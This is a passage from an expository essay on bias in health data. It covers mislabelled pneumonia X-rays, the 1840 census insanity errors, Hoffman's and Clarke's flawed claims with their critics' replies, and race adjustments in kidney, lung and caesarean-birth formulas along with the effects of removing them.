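A remedy for one of these problems does not necessarily work for another. Making a network ignore age would help if age were a spurious cue, but it would make an Alzheimer's model worse. Rebalancing two groups does not help if half of the labels in one of them are wrong. Several of the cases above fit the scheme fairly well. The cost score had a label that meant different things for Black and White patients, which is an annotation problem. The oximeter gives different readings for the same lack of oxygen in the two groups, which is closest to a presentation problem.

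The data may not show which disparity is present. Suppose that two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, labeled from radiologists' reports, and that the labels show pneumonia in 200 images from the first hospital and 100 from the second. The second hospital may really have half as many cases. Alternatively, both may have 200 cases, but the second takes its X-rays earlier in the illness, when half of the cases are still too faint to report. Or both may have 200 visible cases, but radiologists at the second hospital write "pneumonia" only when they are sure. A network that reproduces every label would get a perfect test score in all three situations, but in each of the last two it would miss 100 sick patients.

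Examining the images more closely is of limited help because different causal structures can fit the same data. Jones and colleagues conclude that any method for measuring or correcting bias relies on an assumption about how the data arose, whether or not its users state it.

In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues offer two explanations for Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%. The first is a disparity in prevalence. Most of the hospital's X-rays were portable ones of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so pneumonia may have been far more common there. The second is a disparity in annotation. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted an image as positive when a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each disparity contributed. To find out, radiologists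 would have to reread a sample of X-rays from all three sites by the same standard.

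## How did early health statistics on race and on women mislead?

Nineteenth-century statisticians faced the same problem as the researchers who compared pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH. A gap between two groups' recorded rates can come from real differences between the groups or from the way the records were made. Three claims from that period were widely believed: that freedom made Black Americans insane, that Black Americans were dying out from an inherited weakness, and that study ruined women's health. Their proponents relied on poor or one-sided records and did not compare groups living under equal conditions. They attributed the gaps to the nature of Black people or of women without testing other explanations. In each case, a critic published a sound reply within a few years.

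### The 1840 census

The US census of 1840 was the first to count people whom officials classed as "insane and idiots", a category that covered both mental illness and intellectual disability. Marshals went from house to house and entered white and Black people in separate columns. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, set out the totals in *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (1844).

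| | Black residents | Recorded as insane | Rate among Black residents | Rate among white residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free states | 171,894 | 1,191 | 1 in 144 | 1 in 995 |
| Slave states | 2,701,491 | 1,734 | 1 in 1,558 | 1 in 945 |

Insanity thus appeared to be about eleven times as common among Black people in the North as in the South, while rates among white people barely differed. According to the Library of Virginia's *Slavery, Madness and the 1840 Census* (2020), the *Southern Literary Messenger*, a prominent Richmond magazine, used the figures in June 1843 to predict that general emancipation would eventually be fatal to Black Americans.

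Even if every entry had been correct, the table would not have compared freedom with slavery, because the census form grouped free and enslaved Black people with mental disorders together. Delaware, for example, counted as a slave state and had a rate of 1 in 697, but most of its Black residents were already free.

Many of the entries were wrong. Jarvis knew that the 133 Black "lunatics" listed in Worcester, Massachusetts, were the white patients of the state hospital there. Correcting this error changed the state's rate of insanity among Black residents from 1 in 43 to 1 in 129. He then compared, for every town, city and county in the country, the number of Black residents with the number of Black people recorded as insane. The entries for Shelby, New York, listed one Black resident but seven insane Black people, and those for many other towns listed insane Black people but no Black residents.

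In a memorial that the American Statistical Association sent to Congress in late 1844, Jarvis and two colleagues traced some of the errors to their sources. The Worcester marshal contradicted himself, listing 133 Black patients in the hospital superintendent's household on one page and no Black people in it on another. In Pepperell, the marshal correctly recorded 15 white people as insane, but a clerk copied them into the Black column. Jarvis and his colleagues blamed the printers for a large share of the remaining errors. Members of the Massachusetts Medical Society also questioned almost every householder in the state who was reported to have a disabled Black person at home. Nearly all replied that they had no such person, and most of these households had a disabled white person whom the marshals had not reported.

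Mistakes of this kind distort the smaller group's rate most, and the free states had 56 white residents for every Black one. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 was insane in every group and region, and that clerks put 10% of each race's cases in the other race's column. In the North, the Black column would lose 17 of its 172 true cases and gain 956 white ones, for a rate of 1 in 155. In the South, it would lose 270 of 2,701 and gain 463, for a rate of 1 in 933. The same error rate everywhere would make Black Northerners look six times as prone to insanity as Black Southerners. The recorded rate for Black Southerners was even lower than 1 in 933, so marshals there may also have missed many cases.

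James McCune Smith, a Black physician in New York, calculated how much of the Northern total was demonstrably false. His memorial to the Senate on behalf of the city's Black residents, reprinted as *Protest Against Racism*, counted 186 insane Black people whom the census had placed in towns with no Black residents. Adding the excess in other towns and the Worcester patients brought the total to 346 of the 1,199 cases in the free states. That left 853, or about 1 in 200 Black residents, which Smith still considered far too many. He was probably right, because this check catches a misplaced case only where it makes the count impossible. It would have missed a white patient entered as Black in Philadelphia, which had thousands of Black residents. Smith therefore also looked for outside evidence. The physician of Maine's asylum reported fewer than five insane Black people in that state, where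 the census had counted 94.

#### What politicians and doctors did with the figures

Three months after Jarvis's article appeared, Secretary of State John C. Calhoun cited the census to defend the annexation of Texas, and with it slavery there, against British objections. In *Letter from John C. Calhoun to Richard Pakenham* (1844), addressed to the British minister in Washington, he argued that Black people had sunk into vice, poverty and insanity wherever states had freed them. Former president John Quincy Adams, then a congressman, repeatedly raised the census's errors in the House. Calhoun first denied that there were serious errors, then, under pressure, asked William Weaver, a slaveholder who had run the census, to investigate.

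In his report of January 1845, Weaver admitted the mistake at Worcester. He found that Jarvis had misread the figures for 11 of the 79 places where insane Black people outnumbered Black residents, and he attributed most of the others to vagrants. He also argued that errors were as likely on one side as on the other and would roughly cancel out. Equal error rates would not cancel out, as the example above shows, because they move far more white cases into the Black column than Black cases out of it.

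Jarvis did find readers, even in the South. A medical journal in Louisville, in the slave state of Kentucky, accepted his findings in *Jarvis on Insanity* (1844) within a month. The Library of Virginia recounts that Congress consulted him when it planned the 1850 census, which recorded every free person by name. *Foreshadowing Du Bois* (Harris, 2024) describes how Smith publicized Jarvis's work in letters to the *New York Tribune*. But the government never corrected the 1840 figures, and doctors went on using them.

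One of these doctors, a Chicago medical professor named Evans, knew about the "gross errors". In *Observations on Insanity, and Its Treatment in Private Practice* (1846), he corrected the Massachusetts total but left the other states as they were, and arrived at rates of 1 in 163 for the North and 1 in 1,557 for the South. He took this as evidence that slaves were spared the anxieties of freedom. He also noticed that the rate climbed steadily from Louisiana to Maine and suggested that climate played a part. Misplaced entries would produce the same gradient. Louisiana had more Black residents than white, while Maine had 369 white residents for each Black one, so even a few white cases in the wrong column would greatly inflate Maine's figure.

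An unsigned article, *Black and White Insanity* (1857), still repeated the false claim that one in fourteen Black people in Maine was insane, and concluded that slavery prevents insanity. The same error appeared in a French textbook published that year, and *Statistics of Insanity in the United States* tried to correct it with figures from the 1850 census. In 1884 *Remarkable Facts Relating to Insanity in the United States* revived the argument with 1880 rates of 1 in 540 among Black Northerners and 1 in 1,235 among Black Southerners. By 1880 slavery had been illegal in both regions for fifteen years, so the gap could hardly reflect a difference between slavery and freedom. Southern states may simply have counted fewer Black patients because they had fewer asylum places for them.

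### Hoffman on Black mortality

In *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896), Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential Insurance Company, reported death rates in ten large cities of 32.61 per 1,000 Black residents and 20.12 per 1,000 white residents. The gap was real, but he attributed it to heredity and predicted that Black Americans would die out. He also cited measurements of lung capacity, a practice that continued in medicine long afterward.

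Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, replied the next year in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1897). He asked whether Black people died more often than white people of the same class in the same surroundings, a question Hoffman had not tried to answer. By Hoffman's own account, half of the Black children who died had never seen a doctor.

Suppose that in a hypothetical city, 35 of every 1,000 people in crowded tenements die each year, compared with 15 of every 1,000 in better housing, whatever their race. If 85% of Black residents and 25% of white residents live in tenements, the death rates are 32 per 1,000 for Black residents and 20 per 1,000 for white residents, almost exactly Hoffman's figures. Race affects survival in this city only through housing, so moving people to better homes would close the gap.

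Hoffman was born in Germany and had offered his foreign origin as proof of his impartiality. Miller cited figures for German cities from the 1880 US census.

| American city | Deaths per 1,000 Black residents | German city | Deaths per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 32.8 | Munich | 33.4 |
| Washington | 32.6 | Breslau | 31.6 |
| Louisville | 30.7 | Königsberg | 31.5 |
| New Orleans | 30.4 | Strasbourg | 29.6 |
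| Richmond | 28.5 | Cologne | 27.0 |

Munich also had such death rates, as did the white residents of New Orleans, who by Hoffman's own figures died at a rate of 59.60 per 1,000 in the 1850s. These rates refute the claim that only a trait peculiar to Black people could explain Hoffman's numbers. They do not show that Black and German families were equally healthy, because they are crude rates, which depend partly on how many infants and old people a city has.

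Miller also cited Black death rates that had fallen faster than heredity can change. The rate in Washington fell from 40.78 per 1,000 in 1876 to 29.54 in 1896, and the rate in Memphis halved in about ten years. Hoffman's forecast of extinction relied on the 1890 census, in which growth of the Black population dropped suddenly from 22% to 13.5% a decade. Miller suspected an undercount, and pointed out that the white population would have grown by only 13.35% without immigration.

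Army data came closest to a comparison under equal conditions, because Black and white soldiers were of similar age and had the same food, work and medical care. The death rate among Black soldiers averaged 9.07 per 1,000 from 1883 to 1892. By 1895 it was 5.03, lower than the rate among white soldiers. The army chose healthy men, and one year of low mortality in a small force proves little, but this evidence was more directly relevant to Hoffman's claim than anything in his city tables.

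Some of Miller's arguments were weaker. He noted that Mississippi's overall death rate in 1880 was lower than that of Massachusetts, but Southern officials recorded deaths less completely. He also accepted a doctor's recollection that insanity and tuberculosis had been rare among Black Southerners before emancipation, a belief that the 1840 census had helped spread. He was suitably cautious in concluding that Hoffman's case was "not proven".

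W. E. B. Du Bois, a sociologist at Atlanta University, had more data when he edited *The Health and Physique of the Negro American* (1906). He argued that dividing the population by social and economic condition would remove almost all of the racial difference in mortality. Hoffman thought tuberculosis alone would seal the fate of Black Americans, but Du Bois considered it a social disease. Some white districts of New York and Chicago had higher rates of it than the Black populations of some other cities. Du Bois lacked the records to match individuals by income and housing, so he could not measure how much of the gap would remain. But Hoffman had left out the right comparison group, poor white people with similar death rates.

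Hoffman had a larger audience than his critics. The American Economic Association published his book, while Miller's review came out as a 25-cent pamphlet from the new American Negro Academy. Prudential had been paying lower benefits on Black customers' policies since 1881, and the book gave insurers a statistical defence for treating Black customers worse or turning them away. Miller reports that Hoffman also told philanthropists that their work in Black education rested on wrong principles. Miller and Du Bois have more readers in medicine now. In *Reassessing the Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, Kamalumpundi, Gonzalez Bravo and colleagues (2024) treat the two men's criticism as groundwork for the current debate over race in clinical formulas.

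### Clarke and Jacobi on women's education

Edward Clarke, a Boston physician and former Harvard professor, had even less data than Hoffman. In *Sex in Education* (1873), he argued that the body has a limited supply of energy, and that a girl who studied as steadily as a boy during puberty would deprive her reproductive organs of energy, which could cause lifelong illness or infertility. He wanted girls to study less than boys and to rest during menstruation. His evidence was a handful of case histories, including that of a student who fainted at Vassar, then a women's college.

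All of these women were ill, which is why Clarke knew about them. Suppose that 10% of young women fall ill whether they study or not, and that half of the 1,000 young women in a town are students. There will be 50 sick students and 50 other sick women. A doctor whose patients come from families rich enough to educate their daughters may see only the 50 students, and every case will seem to confirm that study is harmful. To test the idea, Clarke needed to know how many students stayed well and how many women fell ill without studying, but he found out neither.

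Mary Putnam Jacobi, a New York physician, sent out 1,000 questionnaires about menstruation, health, education and work to collect the missing information, and received 268 replies. About 35% of the women who answered reported no pain, discomfort or weakness during menstruation. Exercise in the school years, a thorough education and steady work were associated with freedom from pain, the reverse of what Clarke's theory implied. Jacobi also measured the pulse, temperature, muscular strength and urinary urea of a small number of women through their monthly cycles, and found no loss of strength that would call for rest. In *The Question of Rest for Women during Menstruation* (1877), she concluded that well-nourished women did not need to rest during menstruation.

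Jacobi's survey also had weaknesses. Nearly three quarters of the questionnaires never came back, and women who were healthy, educated or annoyed by Clarke may have been most likely to reply. Working women could have reported less pain because women in severe pain every month found it harder to keep a job. The physiological measurements covered too few women to establish what was normal. Her data therefore could not show that study improves health, but they did show that many women studied and worked through menstruation without the harm Clarke had predicted. She had at least asked healthy women as well as sick ones.

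In 1885, an association of women graduates ran a larger survey and received replies from 705 members and other college graduates. About 20% said their health had worsened while they were students, 21% said it had improved, and the rest reported no change. The survey had no comparison group of women who had stayed at home, but its results did not support the idea that college generally made women ill.

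Jacobi's essay won Harvard's Boylston Prize in 1876, though Harvard's medical school did not admit women until 1945. Clarke's book went through 17 editions and gave opponents of coeducation a medical argument. In *Adolescence* (1904), the psychologist G. Stanley Hall still drew on it to argue that girls needed a different education from boys.

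## How did race enter kidney, lung and childbirth formulas, and what followed its removal?

Hoffman and Clarke published their claims in books, where critics could find and answer them. In the twentieth century, similar claims reached patients through race adjustments, which are terms in a clinical formula that change the result according to the patient's recorded race. Many laboratories printed two results for one kidney test, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and the doctor chose between them. Formulas for lung function and for childbirth after a caesarean also had race terms. In all three cases, researchers found a real difference between group averages in American data and built it into a formula before anyone knew its cause.

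### The kidney equations

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 m². A rate that stays below 60 mL per minute counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring the rate directly is slow and expensive because staff have to give the patient a marker substance and collect timed samples of blood and urine. Laboratories therefore estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as filtration falls. But creatinine also depends on muscle mass, diet and some drugs, so two people with equally good kidneys can have different levels. The equations used to estimate the rate include age and sex to account for part of that difference.

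Race was added to equations for estimating kidney function in 1999. The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) trial, which tested low-protein diets, had measured kidney filtration directly in 1,628 patients with kidney disease. Its researchers fitted an equation for estimating filtration to data from 1,070 of them and tested it on the other 558. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes how the equation came to include race. Black patients had higher measured filtration, on average, than White patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, so the widely used version of the equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21. To explain the difference, the researchers cited earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle. Those studies relied on convenience samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle, and the MDRD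 team did not show that muscle accounted for the difference in its own patients.

The race data were also poor. The analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 "others" as White. According to *How Bias Persists*, from Brigham and Women's Hospital, a 2006 follow-up paper stated that staff had assigned ethnicity, probably by looking at skin colour. In March 2021 someone changed that sentence, without explanation, to say that participants had reported their own ethnicity.

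The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a new equation in 2009, based on 8,254 people from ten studies. It was more accurate for patients with healthier kidneys, but it kept a race term, now 1.159. Of the 8,254 people, 1,807 came from one trial of Black Americans with high blood pressure. That trial enrolled nobody with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year.

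The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases still prints the 2009 equation, in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, so that doctors can interpret old results:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

The 2021 replacement, as given in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, has the same form without race:

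eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

eGFR is the estimated rate and Scr is creatinine in mg/dL. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men in the first equation, and −0.241 and −0.302 in the second. When creatinine is above κ, only the "max" term varies with it, and the estimate falls steeply as creatinine rises.

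Take a man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.6, which is four times κ.

- 2009, recorded as non-Black: 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50 ≈ 18.6
- 2009, recorded as Black: 18.6 × 1.159 ≈ 21.5
- 2021, any race: 142 × 4^−1.200 × 0.9938^50 ≈ 19.7

*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States who are not yet on dialysis can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their filtration rate drops to 20. Under the 2009 equation, this man's waiting time could start at once if his record listed him as White, but not if it listed him as Black. A non-Black man of his age reached the threshold at a creatinine level of about 3.4, and a Black man at about 3.8. If his filtration rate were falling by 3 units a year, the race term would delay the start of his waiting time by about eleven months. The 2021 equation puts the threshold at a creatinine level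 of about 3.6 for all men of 50, so those who are not Black now qualify slightly later than before.

### Testing the muscle explanation

If extra muscle explains the creatinine gap, the gap should disappear among people with the same amount of muscle. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this in 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black, whose kidney filtration had been measured directly. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, Black participants filtered 12.8% more. Adjusting for height, fat-free mass, an electrical measure of body composition and the creatinine in a day's urine reduced this to 8.7%. Diet probably doesn't explain the rest, because Black participants ate slightly less protein. The researchers also found no difference in how much creatinine the kidneys secreted in addition to what they filtered.

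Other work gives muscle a larger role. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* cites an analysis from the same cohort in which adjusting for body composition reduced the gap from 20% to 3.3%. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which defends the race term, cites a national survey in which Black Americans averaged 11% more muscle than White Americans. Muscle probably explains some of the gap, but how much is unsettled. Even if it explained the whole gap, race would be a crude proxy for muscle. A slight, elderly Black woman would get the same 15.9% increase as a Black weightlifter, and a White weightlifter would get none.

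Hsu and colleagues also replaced race with each participant's share of African genetic ancestry, and the estimates were about as accurate. This does not establish a genetic cause because, as they caution, ancestry in the United States is correlated with race and so with income and other social conditions. Evidence from other countries weakens the genetic explanation, since a trait shared by everyone of African descent should have made the Black coefficient work there too. Mohottige and colleagues report that equations with the coefficient performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and substantially overestimated filtration in two groups of people of African descent living in Europe.

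The clearest result came from blood tests for cystatin C, a small protein that the kidneys also filter and whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. At the same measured filtration rate, Black and non-Black participants differed in cystatin C by 0.03%, and adding race to an equation based on cystatin C brought no meaningful improvement. The race term had apparently been correcting for a weakness of creatinine as a marker, whatever its source.

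### Accuracy after the change

By 2021 some hospitals had stopped multiplying by 1.159, so Black patients got the result the old equation gave everyone else. CKD-EPI instead refitted the equation without race, and tested both options on 4,050 people from other studies, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error, in the usual units, and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate.

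| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, non-Black participants | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

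The old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were in this test, though an equation with a race term had no clear bias in the cohort of Hsu and colleagues. The new creatinine equation makes Black patients' kidneys look less healthy than they were, and it widens the difference between the two groups' median errors from 3.2 to 7.6. However, the two groups are now almost equally likely to get an estimate within 30% of the truth, partly because non-Black patients' estimates got worse. Someone who cares most about equal treatment at a fixed cut-off and someone who cares most about large individual errors could reasonably rank the other rows of the table differently, but both should prefer the last row. Hsu and colleagues opposed removing race from creatinine equations for this reason and recommended cystatin C, which costs more and which laboratories had yet to standardize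 fully.

*CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European laboratory federation instead keeps the 2009 equation without the Black multiplier, because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population, and encourages wider use of cystatin C. In the American test, this version was the most accurate creatinine equation for non-Black people but had the largest median error for Black people. It may do less harm in Europe if the multiplier was too large for Black Europeans.

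The new equation also changed who is counted as having kidney disease. CKD-EPI applied it to a national health survey from 1999 to 2002 and scaled the results to the adult population of 2019. The estimated number of Black adults with chronic kidney disease rose from 4.56 million to 5.18 million, while the number of other adults with it fell from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. A diagnosis can lead to earlier treatment and referral to a specialist. Under this projection, some Black patients would gain that chance and a larger number of non-Black patients would lose it, though some of those losing the diagnosis may never have needed it.

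A lower estimate can also lead doctors to withdraw treatment. Doctors stop metformin, a standard diabetes drug, when the rate falls below 30. In the same projection, the number of Black adults below 30 rose from 0.45 million to 0.49 million, and the number of other adults below 30 fell from 1.10 million to 0.81 million. Not all of these adults have diabetes, so the changes are only upper limits on how many people could lose or gain eligibility for metformin. The new equation could also keep non-Black patients on the drug after their kidneys can no longer clear it, if their true rate is lower than the estimate.

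### Waiting time given back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the American transplant list, barred race-based estimates of kidney function in mid-2022. In January 2023, according to The Markup (2025), hospitals also had to review the Black patients already on their lists. Staff searched old laboratory results for the date when each patient would have qualified without the race term, and credited the patient with waiting time from that date. Patients who have waited longer get higher priority.

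In the main evaluation, summarised by HealthDay (2026), Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 kidney transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black. By June 2025, hospitals had credited 21,119 people with 51,061 years of waiting time in total. The mean credit was about 2.4 years, higher than the median of 1.7, because some patients had lost far more time than others. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reported credits ranging from one month to 21 years at one hospital.

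When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings relative to the earlier trend. The rate among all other candidates changed by 0.6, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Both rates then gradually declined. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the credited patients, about 35%, had received a kidney by the end of the study.

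Because this was not a randomised trial, something else could have caused the change, but it would have had to raise Black candidates' rate at just that moment without affecting everyone else's. The claim that nobody lost out needs more caution, because moving some people up a priority list moves others down. The total number of transplants was growing over the same period, which may have hidden the disadvantage to other candidates. Even so, if the race term had wrongly delayed the credited patients, some of the people now behind them had been ahead only because of that error.

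Most Black candidates received no credit. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received one in the first year. Some people have no earlier test because they learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail. Others were tested, but the hospital cannot find the results. At the single hospital, 109 of 274 eligible patients received credit, and 104 lacked the required laboratory records. The policy worked best for patients who had seen doctors regularly for years, so it probably missed some of those whom poor access to care had already harmed. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, nephrologist Pranav Garimella argued that the policy was a one-time correction for a past wrong, and that getting patients onto the list remains the harder problem.

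### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, American machines also lowered the expected value by 10–15% for Black patients and by 4–6% for Asian patients.

In *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014), the historian Lundy Braun traces the idea that Black people have lower lung capacity to American slavery. Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor and defender of slavery, reported in 1851 that Black people's lung capacity was about 20% lower than white people's, and argued that forced labour improved their health. After the Civil War, the astronomer Benjamin Gould published measurements of thousands of Union soldiers, in which Black men again had smaller capacities. He did not account for the men's living conditions, though many of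 the Black soldiers had recently been slaves. Hoffman drew on Gould's figures. Later researchers kept finding a gap, and manufacturers built it into spirometers as a percentage correction.

The percentage of the expected volume can decide whether a person counts as ill. If a Black man blows out 3.4 litres and the expected volume for a White man of his age and height is 4.5 litres, his result is 76%, below a common cut-off of 80%. A 12% correction for race lowers the expected volume to 3.96 litres, and his result becomes a normal 86%. In 1999 the insulation maker Owens Corning, facing claims over asbestos, asked a Baltimore court to apply the lower standard to Black workers, which would have made it harder for them to prove that their lungs were damaged.

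A smaller measured volume could have several causes. Some people have shorter trunks and longer legs than others of the same height, which leaves less room for their lungs without any disease. Premature birth, childhood infections, polluted air and dangerous work can reduce lung growth or damage the lungs. If the "healthy" Black people in a reference sample were exposed to more of these hazards, a separate standard for Black people treats the damage as normal.

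Body shape accounts for part of the gap. In an American national survey, Harik-Khan and colleagues (2001) found that sitting height explained more than a third of it, but about half remained after they also accounted for poverty and education. Kumar and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Ancestry in Lung-Function Predictions*, found lower lung function among Black Americans with more African ancestry. That finding has the same weakness as the kidney result. The remaining gap could still be partly innate, but nobody has measured lifelong exposure to dust, smoke and poverty well enough to tell.

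It matters more to a doctor whether the correction helps identify who is ill or will become ill. In *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), Diao, He and colleagues used data from 369,077 people to compare race-specific equations with the race-neutral set published in 2022 by the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group. Both sets predicted respiratory symptoms, new disease and death about equally well. If smaller lungs were harmless in Black people, the race-specific equations should have predicted these outcomes better.

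Even with equal accuracy, a change of reference values moves many people across fixed thresholds. Diao and colleagues projected the effects for the United States:

- The new values would change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. One category of impairment, without blocked airways, would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among White people.
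- About 2.3 million people would see a change in their eligibility for certain jobs, such as firefighting.
- Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

These projections come from applying the equations to survey data, so they assume that clinics and agencies keep their old thresholds. If an agency changed its threshold along with the equation, some of the losses would disappear.

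Removing a race adjustment can harm the patients the change was meant to help. Surgeons use lung function to judge whether a patient with lung cancer can survive losing part of a lung. In *Clinical Implications of Removing Race-Corrected Pulmonary Function Tests for African American Patients Requiring Surgery for Lung Cancer*, Bonner and colleagues (2023) described a hypothetical Black patient to surgeons, reporting the same lung function as either race-corrected or race-neutral results. About 79% recommended removing a whole lobe, the standard operation, when the results were race-corrected, compared with 53% when they were race-neutral. Surgeons learned what counts as a safe result using race-corrected numbers. Without evidence about outcomes at each level of the race-neutral numbers, they may deny some Black patients an operation that could cure them. The survey measured only what surgeons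 said they would do, and in practice they can order further tests.

### Birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another or attempt labour. Labour usually ends in a vaginal birth with a quicker recovery, but a failed attempt means an emergency operation, and in rare cases the old scar tears. *Development of a Nomogram for Prediction of Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (Grobman, Lai and colleagues, 2007) introduced a calculator to help with the decision. It was built from the records of women who had attempted labour at 19 American academic hospitals. The calculator used age, body mass index (BMI), earlier births and the reason for the first caesarean, plus two terms that roughly halved the predicted odds of success for Black and Hispanic women.

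For a woman of 30 with a BMI of 25, no earlier vaginal birth and no recurring medical reason for a caesarean:

log-odds = 3.766 − 0.039 × 30 − 0.060 × 25 = 1.096, a 75% chance of vaginal birth

If she is Black, the calculator subtracts 0.671 and the chance falls to 60%. If she is Hispanic, it subtracts 0.680 and the result is almost the same. This agrees with NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, which describes the old predictions as 20% lower for Black and Hispanic women. It also notes that these predictions were likely to affect the obstetrician's advice.

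Vyas, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging the Use of Race in the Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Section Calculator*, pointed out that marital status and insurance type were also associated with successful vaginal birth, yet the calculator included race and left them out. Few doctors would think that marriage itself changes how the uterus works. They would look for an explanation in something that accompanies marriage, such as money or support during labour, and the association with race called for the same scrutiny. Usefulness for prediction alone would have justified including insurance as well as race.

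Labour was counted as a "failure" if it ended in a caesarean, which is often a doctor's decision. If doctors lost patience sooner with Black women, the data would contain more failures among them. The calculator would then give later Black patients a lower chance of success, which would discourage them from attempting a vaginal birth.

In 2021 Grobman and colleagues published a new version without race or ethnicity, based on 11,687 births in the same cohort. They used height and weight separately and added treatment for long-term high blood pressure. The AUC was 0.75, the same as for the old calculator, so removing race did not visibly worsen the ranking of patients. However, an overall AUC does not measure calibration within each group. If Black women's recorded success rate remains lower for reasons that the new predictors miss, the calculator will overestimate their chances on average.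 More of them would then have emergency caesareans, while others would have a vaginal birth that they might not have attempted after seeing the old estimate. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advises that a low score should not by itself prevent a woman from attempting labour.

### The position in late 2026

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief published in November by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. A study described in the trade magazine For The Record found 48 clinical calculators that had used race. Only seven of them, including the kidney, lung and childbirth tools, had versions without it. The Markup counted 42 risk calculators still using race or ethnicity in March 2025, along with 15 drugs, five devices, five laboratory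 tests and one therapy recommendation.

*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, October 2026) reported that health systems had adopted even the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In New York City, the coalition against race adjustments found in its 2021 to 2023 evaluation, published by the NYC Health Department, that seven participating health systems had removed race from one of its three priority formulas. Transplant hospitals removed race from kidney formulas faster because the national transplant network required it.

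Drug dosing is the newest area of change. In June 2026 five American pharmacy organisations joined the National Kidney Foundation (2026) in calling for the 2021 equation to replace the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which pharmacists have used since the 1970s to adjust doses for weak kidneys. Cockcroft-Gault has no race term, so the "race-free" label that supporters give the 2021 equation does not distinguish the two. The inventors of Cockcroft-Gault derived it from data on 249 men, before laboratories standardised creatinine tests, and pharmacists disagree about which body weight to use in it. The statement cites studies in which the 2021 equation, adjusted for body size, better predicted how fast patients cleared the antibiotics vancomycin, cefepime, meropenem and the aminoglycosides.

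No such studies exist for most other drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, and some pharmacists want that research done first for high-risk drugs and patients. Manufacturers set many existing doses using Cockcroft-Gault, so a patient whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of a cut-off could get a dose that nobody tested at that level of kidney function. The statement allows exceptions for current trials of drugs with a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose. In July the National Kidney Foundation started a national group of pharmacists, doctors, laboratories and record-software companies to help hospitals make the switch.

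## Which errors recur in modern studies of race and health?

Other influential claims about race and health failed for different reasons than the race terms in clinical formulas did, sometimes even though the data behind them were good. For example, a 1999 experiment on chest pain was carefully designed, but most people who heard about it learned the wrong number.

### An odds ratio read as a probability

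American hospital records from the 1980s and 1990s showed that Black patients and women with heart disease had fewer invasive procedures than White patients and men. The records could not show whether doctors were responsible, because the groups also differed in insurance, preferences and illness. *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) removed those differences by experiment. Eight actors, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70), wore identical gowns and read the same scripts about chest pain on film. At two medical conferences, 720 primary care doctors each watched one randomly chosen film and saw the patient's test results, which always included an abnormal stress test. The doctors decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads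 a thin tube into the heart to examine it.

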